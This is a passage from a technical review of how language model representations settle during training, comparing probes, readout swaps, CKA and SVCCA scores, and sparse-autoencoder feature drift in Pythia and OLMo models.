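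The output matrix also moves further from its starting point than the input matrix does. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) studied a version of OLMo-1B with separate input and output matrices. After 20,000 steps, the average cosine similarity between a token's vector and its random initial value was 0.87 in the input matrix and 0.56 in the output matrix. They suggest that the output matrix changes faster because it connects directly to the training loss.

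The output matrix fits awkwardly with bottom-up convergence, which Raghu and colleagues had already qualified for the very top layers. It sits above every layer, yet its largest reorganization comes in roughly the first 1% of training. But neither a burst of change nor a large distance from its starting values shows when a matrix reaches its final state, and in OLMo-2 the output matrix's features kept growing through most of training.

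### Subject number before the right verb

He and colleagues tested availability mainly with subject–verb agreement. The simplest set has 320 prompts like the one about the keys. Half the subjects are plural and every noun between subject and verb is singular, so a model that always preferred "is" would score 50%. The team tested the probe on nouns that were not in its training data. They also decoded each hidden state with the readouts of other checkpoints, excluding the final one, and recorded the best result.

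The table shows accuracy on this set and three others. Prompts in the relative-clause set resemble "The author that admires the senators". In the last set, the model chooses between pronouns such as "herself" and "himself".

| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 | Own readout, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
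| 6.9B, simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, agreement with more varied nouns | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1B, agreement across a relative clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 6.9B, reflexive pronouns | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

At step 512, a probe could recover subject number from the hidden states almost perfectly, while the models' own choices were at chance or worse. The pronoun task had no such gap, so the probe does not outperform the models on every task. The step-0 column is needed as a baseline because a probe can succeed even on an untrained network. On a task about who received an object, the probe scored about 0.92 before training, so a gap on that task is weak evidence of learning.

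In simple agreement, the model's own accuracy had risen by step 1,000, the next checkpoint in this comparison, so the delay lasted fewer than 500 steps.

The readout alone is also unlikely to explain the delay. If the hidden states at step 512 had lacked only a better readout, some later readout should have produced the right verb from them, but no intermediate readout did better than chance. The hidden states must therefore have changed too, and the second term of the decomposition cannot account for the improvement by itself.

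The model scored 0.22 on relative clauses, where the two answers are equally common. Reversing each of its choices would have given the right answer 78% of the time, so information can be present in the logits and still count as unexpressed.

### What a successful probe can and cannot show

Other studies have found similar gaps. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on eight tasks, and on every task the probe could extract the correct output token at checkpoints where the model could not yet produce it. The paper cautions that a probe is a trained classifier, so its success does not show that the model can use the information.

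Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. The released base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. Some of the probe's success came from the architecture, since a probe on the untrained network already scored 37.2%. The probe also read activations that still had 39 layers to pass through, so the model's failure to answer correctly could arise in any of those layers or in the readout.

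Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why a probe outperforming the model's answers does not establish a bottleneck at the readout. Suppose the correct answer is either A or B. The model always gives A a logit of 0, and gives B a logit of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. It therefore always answers A, and a probe on the hidden state easily outperforms it. But the readout has kept the information about which answer is correct, since it can always be recovered from B's logit.

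Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared two decoders on Pythia-1.4B, one fitted to the final hidden state and one to the logits of 25 candidate answers. The prompts paired six names with six tasks and then asked for one name's task. On the questions that the finished model got wrong, the state decoder was right 14% of the time and the logit decoder 18%, with no reliable difference in their loss. Both scores are close to the 17% expected from guessing among the six tasks in the prompt, so this is weak evidence against a bottleneck. In a separate test with a probe at one chosen layer, they found no delay between when the probe's performance began to rise and when the model's did. But the probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so they could have missed an earlier start.

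### Decoding early states with later readouts

Readout swaps test the readout more directly because they hold the hidden state fixed and need no trained classifier. He and colleagues ran them on Pythia-1B with 173,229 next-token predictions from Wikipedia in nine languages. On step-256 hidden states, the step-1,000 readout lowered the average loss by 1.50 nats compared with the model's own readout. This is equivalent to multiplying the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 4.5. On step-512 states, the loss fell by 0.15 nats.

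The results differ widely between languages, which the average doesn't show. For some of the languages, the table gives the best readout for step-256 states and the gain from using it. For step-512 states, the best readout was the one from step 1,000 in every language.

| Language | Share of predictions | Best readout for step-256 states | Gain, step-256 states (nats) | Gain, step-512 states (nats) |
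|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.3% | Step 512 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Russian | 6.1% | Step 512 | 1.03 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 14.6% | Step 1,000 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| Hindi | 11.5% | Step 1,000 | 2.04 | 0.14 |
| Thai | 12.8% | Step 2,000 | 2.54 | 0.22 |
| All nine | 100% | Step 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.15 |

English makes up about 97% of Pythia's training text but only 2.3% of this test. On English, applying the step-1,000 readout to step-256 states made predictions worse by 0.73 nats, and the best readout improved them by only 0.05 nats. The headline figure of 1.50 nats therefore mostly describes scripts that the model rarely saw in training. This may be because rare tokens take longer to get useful rows in the output matrix. Papadimitriou and Prince found that the vectors of frequent words reach their final arrangement first. He et al. say that their test cannot separate the effects of language, script,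 training share and tokenization.

A swap can also change the result simply because the two readouts differ in scale or orientation. The team repeated the next-token swaps after matching each later readout to the model's own in average row, scale, row length or rotation. The best readout for the step-256 and step-512 states stayed the same each time. This check used only the first 16,352 predictions, mostly in English and Russian, so it left out the languages with the largest gains.

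The same control gave a different result for agreement. Pythia-1B's step-1,000 states produced the right verb 80.0% of the time with the readout from that step and 92.5% of the time with the final readout. Matching the scale or the row lengths changed almost nothing, but rotating the final readout to fit the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%.

A rotation preserves every angle and distance between the rows, so the final readout's gain should have survived if it came from how the tokens relate to one another. Instead, the gain depended on which way the rows point relative to the early hidden state. This could be a coincidence of coordinates, in which case we could learn little from the "keys" example about how the readout develops. Or the final rows for "is" and "are" may point along a direction that already separates singular from plural in the early state.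 The rotation could easily turn those rows away from that direction, because it is a best fit over the whole vocabulary.

Another experiment supports the second explanation. He and colleagues found eight features in the final readout that carried most of the agreement margin. Removing them from the reconstructed readout lowered its accuracy on step-1,000 states from 90.0% to 48.7%, while removing eight comparable features gave 93.1%. When they removed the same eight directions from the hidden states, without any rotation, the step-1,000 readout's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 50.0%, although the directions made up at most 1% of the hidden states' length. The early readout therefore already used directions that the final readout uses. This was shown only for agreement at one checkpoint of one model, and the same search found no similarly small set of features for the task about who received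 an object.

### Changing the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues used their four 31-million-parameter models to find out what controls the readout's timing, which swaps cannot show. All four started from the same weights and trained on the same data. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, and the fourth had half the usual warm-up.

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peak | Step of fastest change in feature norms | Loss at step 128, relative to standard (nats) | Final loss (nats) |
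|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 128 | 2,048 | +0.88 | 3.41 |
| Standard | 64 | 1,024 | 0 | 3.38 |
| Standard, half warm-up | 64 | 1,024 | not given | 3.35 |
| Four times | 32 | 512 | −1.20 | 3.37 |

Each fourfold increase in the learning rate moved the typical feature's peak one checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 to 32. It also changed the early loss greatly, but the final losses agree within 0.06 nats. The models were learning to use the readout at different speeds, so a comparison at step 128 would have made one look far better than another.

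The early gap between probe and prediction also depended on the learning rate, and was larger when the readout learned more slowly. Here the probe predicted how common the next token was, on a four-level scale. In the slowest run, the step-512 readout lowered the loss on step-256 states by 0.91 nats, and this gain remained after rotation. In the fastest run, the hidden states from each step had the lowest loss with the readout from the same step.

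At the standard learning rate, however, swaps gained at most 0.05 nats. These models were tested on the same mostly English collection that Pythia was trained on, and the figure is close to the English result for Pythia-1B. An ordinary readout seems to lag very little by step 256 on the kind of text a model mainly trains on. A large lag appeared only with unfamiliar scripts or an artificially slow readout.

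The experiment shows that the readout's learning rate can change the timing, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a larger model. Each setting was run only once. The checkpoints double in step number, so the smallest shift that could appear is one checkpoint. The readout holds about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. The runs also stopped at 10 billion tokens, before the learning rate had begun to fall noticeably, so "final" loss means the loss at that point, not after a complete training run.

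### Dating convergence from outputs

Measurements of hidden states, such as CKA between checkpoints or the firing patterns of SAE features, do not pass through the readout, so a slow readout cannot distort them directly. Dates based on the model's predictions are easier to distort. The readout reorganizes during the early rise in agreement accuracy that Bayazit and colleagues saw in Pythia, and also during the period when Fehlauer and colleagues saw the outputs of separately trained copies diverge. Some of that divergence could come from differences between the copies' readouts.

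For simple agreement, the possible dating error is small relative to the whole training run. In Pythia-1B, a probe would date subject number to step 512 or earlier, and the model's outputs would date it to about step 1,000, a difference of 0.3% of training. This matters for ordering events within the first 1% of training, but it could not make a property that settled early seem to settle halfway through.

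On harder tasks, the error has no such limit. At the end of training, a probe on Pythia-6.9B identified perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses like the one about the author and the senators, but the model gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one only 75% of the time. None of the intermediate readouts closed that gap. The correct verb was never the model's top prediction across the whole vocabulary, so a test that required it to be would have given no date.

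## How a layer can look settled while its features move

Rotating the hidden state changes a model's predictions unless the readout rotates with it. CKA and CCA are designed to be unaffected by such a rotation. A study of whole layers and a study of individual features can therefore report very different convergence times for the same layer, and both can be correct.

### Every feature turns and the score stays at 1

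Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features, one along each axis. Later in training, both directions have rotated together by 60 degrees, but the features still fire on the same inputs. Each direction now has a cosine of 0.5 with its original direction. The distances between activation vectors are unchanged, so linear CKA is 1. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones, so CCA is also 1.

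The general case needs one equation. Let the columns of a matrix *D* be the feature directions and let **a** be the list of feature activations for one input. Leaving out the offset and the reconstruction error, the layer's activation vector before and after the change is

$$\mathbf{h} = D\mathbf{a}, \qquad \mathbf{h}' = D'\mathbf{a}$$

with the same **a** both times. If some invertible matrix *M* turns all the old directions into the new ones, so that *D*′ = *MD*, then **h**′ = *M***h**. Invertible linear maps are exactly what CCA disregards, so every correlation is 1. CKA also stays at 1 if *M* is a rotation, with or without uniform scaling.

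Kornblith and colleagues explain why someone might want a score with this property. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, that matrix can absorb the inverse of *M*, and the network computes the same thing as before. In a transformer's residual stream, every later layer and the readout take their input from the same vector, so the weights in all of them would have to compensate. In the agreement task, He and colleagues found that rotating the final readout destroyed its advantage on early hidden states, so orientation can matter a good deal to a prediction.

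CCA misses more than rotations when a layer has no more features than dimensions and their directions are linearly independent. A suitable *M* then exists for any new set of independent directions, so each feature can move independently and CCA will still be 1. For example, if the first of the two features stays where it was and the second turns by 60 degrees, ending up 30 degrees from the first, CCA is still 1. Linear CKA falls to 0.76 if the two activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, because the layer now represents inputs that activate one feature similarly to inputs that activate the other.

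This case may be more realistic than it looks. At the end of training, layer 8 of Pythia-160M had 673 features that fired often enough for Stecher and colleagues to count them as active, fewer than the layer's 768 dimensions. If those features alone made up the activations, they could all change direction independently without lowering CCA. The real layer differs from this case because its dictionary also contains thousands of rarer features.

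### More features than dimensions

A matrix *M* for a layer with *d* dimensions has *d*² adjustable numbers, while *F* feature directions have *dF*. Once *F* is larger than *d*, most ways of moving the features do not correspond to any *M*, and the score generally drops.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show it. Put them along **e**₁, **e**₂ and (**e**₁ + **e**₂)/√2, with uncorrelated activations of variance 1. The layer's two coordinates are then

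$$h_1 = a_1 + \tfrac{a_3}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = a_2 + \tfrac{a_3}{\sqrt{2}}$$

If only the third feature turns, to (**e**₁ − **e**₂)/√2, the first coordinate stays the same, which gives one correlation of 1. The second coordinate becomes *a*₂ − *a*₃/√2. CCA compares what remains of the old and new second coordinates after removing the part that *h*₁ predicts. These remainders each have variance 4/3 and their covariance is 2/3, so the second correlation is 0.5. The CCA average is 0.75, and linear CKA is 0.6.

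One feature moved here and the score fell by a quarter. In the first example every feature moved and the score did not change.

The contrast is larger for a layer with many features. Suppose a layer has 64 random feature directions per dimension, the ratio in Stecher and colleagues' dictionaries, and the features' activations are uncorrelated and equally strong. If each direction turns by 60 degrees independently, the average CCA correlation falls to about 0.5 and linear CKA to about 0.26. If all the directions turn by 60 degrees in one shared rotation, both scores are 1. The cosine between each feature's old and new directions is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

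Real features differ greatly in strength and frequency, so this calculation can't reliably convert a published CKA into an average cosine. But it does limit the possible explanations for a layer with a high CKA and low feature cosines: the features turned mostly together, the score depends on a few strong directions, or the dictionary exaggerates the turning.

### Rare features and the 99% cut-off

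A feature that fires with strength *f* on a fraction *p* of positions contributes a variance of *f*²*p*(1 − *p*), so rare features contribute very little. SVCCA discards the directions with the least variance before it compares representations.

A layer of 100 dimensions might have 100 features, each on its own perpendicular direction and each firing with strength 1. Suppose half of them fire on 10% of positions and half on 0.01%. The rare half then carries 0.1% of the variance, so truncation to 99% of the variance removes all 50 of its directions. Those features could be firing on completely different inputs from the ones they will end up firing on, and SVCCA would still be 1. Even if the rare features fired three times as strongly, their share would stay just under 1% and all 50 directions would still be removed.

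The result also depends on whether the singular values are squared before the cut-off is applied. Raghu and colleagues describe the cut-off as 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. Singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so low-variance directions make up a larger share of their sum than of the total variance. By that formula, the rare half of the imaginary layer accounts for 3.2% of the total, and truncation keeps 35 of its 50 directions. SVCCA then gives those 35 the same weight as the 50 common ones. If the rare features' early firing patterns were unrelated to their final ones, the score would be 50/85, or 0.59, compared with 1 when the singular values are squared.

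CKA has no cut-off, but its preference for high-variance directions would put it at practically 1 in this example too.

### When one direction holds most of the variance

Massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions, cause the opposite problem. Delisle and Tan examined ten language models in November 2026 and found that these activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers along a single direction of the residual stream. The share is 96.4% in Pythia-1.4B.

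With one direction holding that much of the variance, linear CKA would exceed 0.998 as long as that direction had settled, whatever had happened to the rest of the layer. SVCCA does better because it weights the directions it keeps equally, but it keeps only enough of them to explain 99% of the variance. The dominant direction leaves just 2.6 percentage points to reach that threshold, so SVCCA can discard more than a quarter of the variance in the other directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where the dominant direction's share is 99.9%, SVCCA would keep only that direction.

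These shares describe finished models, and the effect varies with depth and over training. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the strongest direction holds only 11% of the variance. At layer 8 of Pythia-160M, the largest activation that Stecher and colleagues recorded more than doubled between steps 10,000 and 40,000, then fell back by the end of training. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's rescaling avoids the problem. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared the separate outputs of attention and MLP blocks, so the 0.998 figure does not apply to their curves. A possible exception is the early MLP blocks that write the massive activations into the stream, since their outputs could be just as lopsided.

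### Two dictionaries for one checkpoint

The feature studies have a different weakness, which is that a second dictionary for the same model can give different directions.

Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs of 32,768 features each, trained on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, and called a feature shared if the two pairings agreed and both cosines were at least 0.7. The 42% of features that passed this test were mostly close copies of their counterparts, while the rest had little connection to theirs. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned counterpart, at an average cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

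The share of a dictionary's features that appeared in no other dictionary fell only slowly with more seeds, and was still about 35% after nine runs. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries four times as large, two runs shared 30% of their features. Longer training raised the overlap and larger dictionaries lowered it. Stecher and colleagues used larger dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did for Pythia and trained them far less, so agreement between their seeds may well be lower.

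The rarest features were the least likely to recur, although some features that did not recur fired quite often. Whole-layer scores miss rare features, so a researcher who uses a dictionary to find them is relying on its least reproducible results.

A feature that isn't shared across runs isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and examined the features that almost never reappeared in other runs. The directions of these features differed from run to run, but together they occupied a region of activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable features did (59% to 65% of the layer's width, against about 80%). The main directions of that region in one run also described the region well in the others. The SAEs therefore found much the same region in each run but divided it into different features. They reproduced this in a synthetic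 model, where SAEs recovered the region but not the true features inside it.

As in the rotation example, but this time with the language model unchanged, a comparison of subspaces would show agreement between the runs, while cosines between individual features would show a large difference. This difference may not matter much for the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features raised prediction error much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often.

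A dictionary that keeps adapting to a changing model can have the same problem. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text written by the one before, and compared each generation with a control trained on real text. An SAE from the original model got steadily worse at reconstructing the later generations' activations, relative to the controls. Training the SAE further on each generation closed most of that gap. A classifier that used all the SAE's features also recovered, but classifiers limited to the best one, two or five features did not, because the information was still there but had spread over more features.

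Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity penalty. If its decoder is a matrix *W* with perpendicular columns of length one, the reconstruction depends only on *WW*ᵀ. Replace *W* with *WQ*, where *Q* is any rotation, and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The reconstruction is identical although every column has moved, so good reconstruction does not guarantee the same features. A sparse autoencoder has less freedom to rotate its columns, since most rotations would make more features fire at once. This argument does not establish how far the features will differ in practice, and the results for a second model, Gemma-2-2B, varied between layers.

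The same limit applies to Xu and colleagues' check on their chain, which did not compare individual features.

### Why the most influential features vary most

Delisle and Tan found that the features that mattered most to a model were the hardest to recover in most of the models they tested, and they traced this to massive activations.

A dictionary can represent the dominant direction, **v**, with one feature that points along it, or with two features that point along (**v** + **u**)/√2 and (**v** − **u**)/√2, where **u** is any direction perpendicular to **v**. When both features fire equally, the **u** parts cancel and only **v** is left. A second run may use a different perpendicular direction, **w**, and represent **v** with (**v** + **w**)/√2 and (**v** − **w**)/√2. If **u** and **w** are also perpendicular to each other, each feature in the first run has a cosine of 0.5 with its counterpart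 in the second. Someone who mistook the two runs for two checkpoints would think the feature had turned by 60 degrees.

Delisle and Tan call these features tiles. Each model's dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred in another run. Tiles took many of the top places in the importance rankings because removing one upsets the cancellation.

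The choice of SAE makes a large difference. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of features isn't penalized for large activations, so its training doesn't favor one way of rebuilding **v** over another. A penalty on activation size favors a single aligned feature, because rebuilding 10**v** takes an activation of 10 from that feature but about 7.1 from each of two tiles, or 14.1 in all. With standard SAEs, which have this penalty, 95% to 100% of the 50 most important features recurred in every model tested. Xu and colleagues used such a penalty and Stecher and colleagues did not, so tiles should have affected Xu's results much less.

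Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE also works. In the affected models, it raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, the share rose from 3–4% to 83–93%. For existing dictionaries, Delisle and Tan suggest leaving out any feature whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This filter excludes less than 4% of active features, and anyone could apply it to the persistent carriers without retraining.

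Even after the correction, only 44% to 68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred. Massive activations explain why the most influential features are unstable, but they don't explain most of the variation that Paulo and Belrose found.

### The baseline that drift needs

To measure how much of the drift between checkpoints comes from the dictionaries, one can train two dictionaries on the same checkpoint, match their features, and compute the cosine between matched directions. Because the model is the same for both, any cosine below 1 comes from the dictionaries. Drift between checkpoints is evidence of change in the model only to the extent that it exceeds the difference between these two dictionaries.

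The baseline must use the same matching rule, training budget and selection of features as the comparison between checkpoints. If the study matches features by firing pattern, the baseline must too, because matching by decoder direction would pick out the pairs whose directions happen to agree. The baseline must also be calculated for the selected features rather than the whole dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, so features that survive a long chain of matches are probably much more reproducible than average.

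A rough correction is possible if the errors of separate dictionaries are unrelated to one another. Write *C* for the measured cosine between checkpoints *t* and *T*, and *B* for the baseline at each checkpoint. The cosine between the underlying directions is then about

$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{C_{t,T}}{\sqrt{B_t\,B_T}}$$

Suppose a feature's direction at step 1,000 has a measured cosine of 0.3 with its final direction. Without correction, that is a turn of 73 degrees. If two dictionaries at the same checkpoint agree with a cosine of only 0.6, the corrected cosine is 0.5 and the turn is 60 degrees. If the dictionaries' cosine is only 0.3, there is no evidence that the model's direction turned.

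The baseline has to come from both checkpoints, because dictionaries may be less reproducible early in training. If the baseline were 0.2 at step 1,000 and 0.6 late in training, a direction that never moved would have a measured cosine with its final state of 0.35 at step 1,000 and 0.6 late in training, which would look like gradual alignment on a plot. This could happen even if every SAE had the same training budget. Some rise of this sort is likely, because Gerasimov and colleagues found few reproducible features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

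Neither of the two main drift results includes such a baseline. Xu and colleagues also ran their chain backwards and saw similar alignment, but that run is not a substitute for the baseline. Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds but did not report cosine similarities between the resulting dictionaries.

One result from Stecher and colleagues counts against dictionary noise explaining all the measured change. The change in firing patterns from one checkpoint to the next had levelled off by step 1,000, as it would if only dictionary noise remained. But the change in decoder directions kept falling through the whole run, and dictionary noise of a constant size would have made it level off too. Therefore, either real movement in the model slowed down, or the dictionaries became more reproducible as the model trained.

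Crosscoders need a different check. Giving a crosscoder the same checkpoint twice would reveal little, because the shared activations should make it learn nearly the same direction both times. A more useful test would train two crosscoders with different seeds, match their features, and check whether each matched feature turns by the same amount in both. He and colleagues note that the overall scale of a feature's decoder norms is arbitrary in their crosscoder, but this would not affect the test because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction.

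### The findings side by side

The table sets out what each study compared with what. "End" means the same layer or feature in the finished model.

| Study | Model | Object measured | Reference point | What settles early | What keeps changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | Two CIFAR-10 image networks | Whole layers, by SVCCA | End | Layers near the input | Upper layers, except the very top |
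| Saphra and Lopez | Two-layer LSTM | Recurrent layers, by SVCCA | End | Second layer, by a small margin | First layer |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Four image classifiers | Whole layers, after alignment | A second network at the same epoch | Nearly all the similarity, within one epoch | Not visible in this comparison |
| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Pythia, 70M to 2.8B | Attention and MLP outputs, by CKA | End | Most layers of the larger models | Most layers of the smaller models |
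| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Pythia-1.4B | Rescaled activations and nearest neighbours | End, and a finished Mamba model | Similarity to both, by 4% of training | Spread of variance, until about 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly Pythia-410M | Features in a chain of SAEs | Same index at the end | Features for single tokens | Decoder directions |
| Stecher and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 410M | About 50 long-lived features in each | Matched feature at the end | Firing patterns, by step 1,000 | Decoder directions |
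| Ge and colleagues | Pythia-160M and 6.9B | Crosscoder features | Same feature at other checkpoints | Many features, soon after step 1,000 | Directions, slowly; complex features arrive later |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM, about 1B | Features' effect on verb agreement | Two or three selected checkpoints | Features for particular words and endings | Broader grammatical features |
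| He and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo-2 | Rows of the readout | Other checkpoints | Word categories, by step 1,000 in Pythia-160M | Feature norms in OLMo-2 |

Diehl Martinez, Xu, Stecher and their colleagues all studied Pythia-410M, so it is the best place to look for a contradiction. Even for this model, though, the CKA scores describe what attention and the MLP add to the residual stream, while both sets of features come from the stream itself. High CKA scores and low cosines for the features could therefore both be correct.

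One experiment would do much to connect the layer and feature results. It would take the residual stream at a single layer and two checkpoints, remove the dominant direction, and compute CKA. It would then match features between the checkpoints and measure their cosines before and after applying the rotation that best aligns the two sets of directions. If the cosines after alignment rose to the same-checkpoint baseline, the features had rotated together, and the layer score would correctly exclude that change. If they stayed well below the baseline, the features had moved relative to one another, and a high CKA would have hidden a real change. The Pythia-70M result in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* points towards the first outcome, since one shared rotation repaired most of the damage from applying a step-3,000 dictionary to the finished model. However, the repair was incomplete, and the result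 covers only one layer of a very small model.
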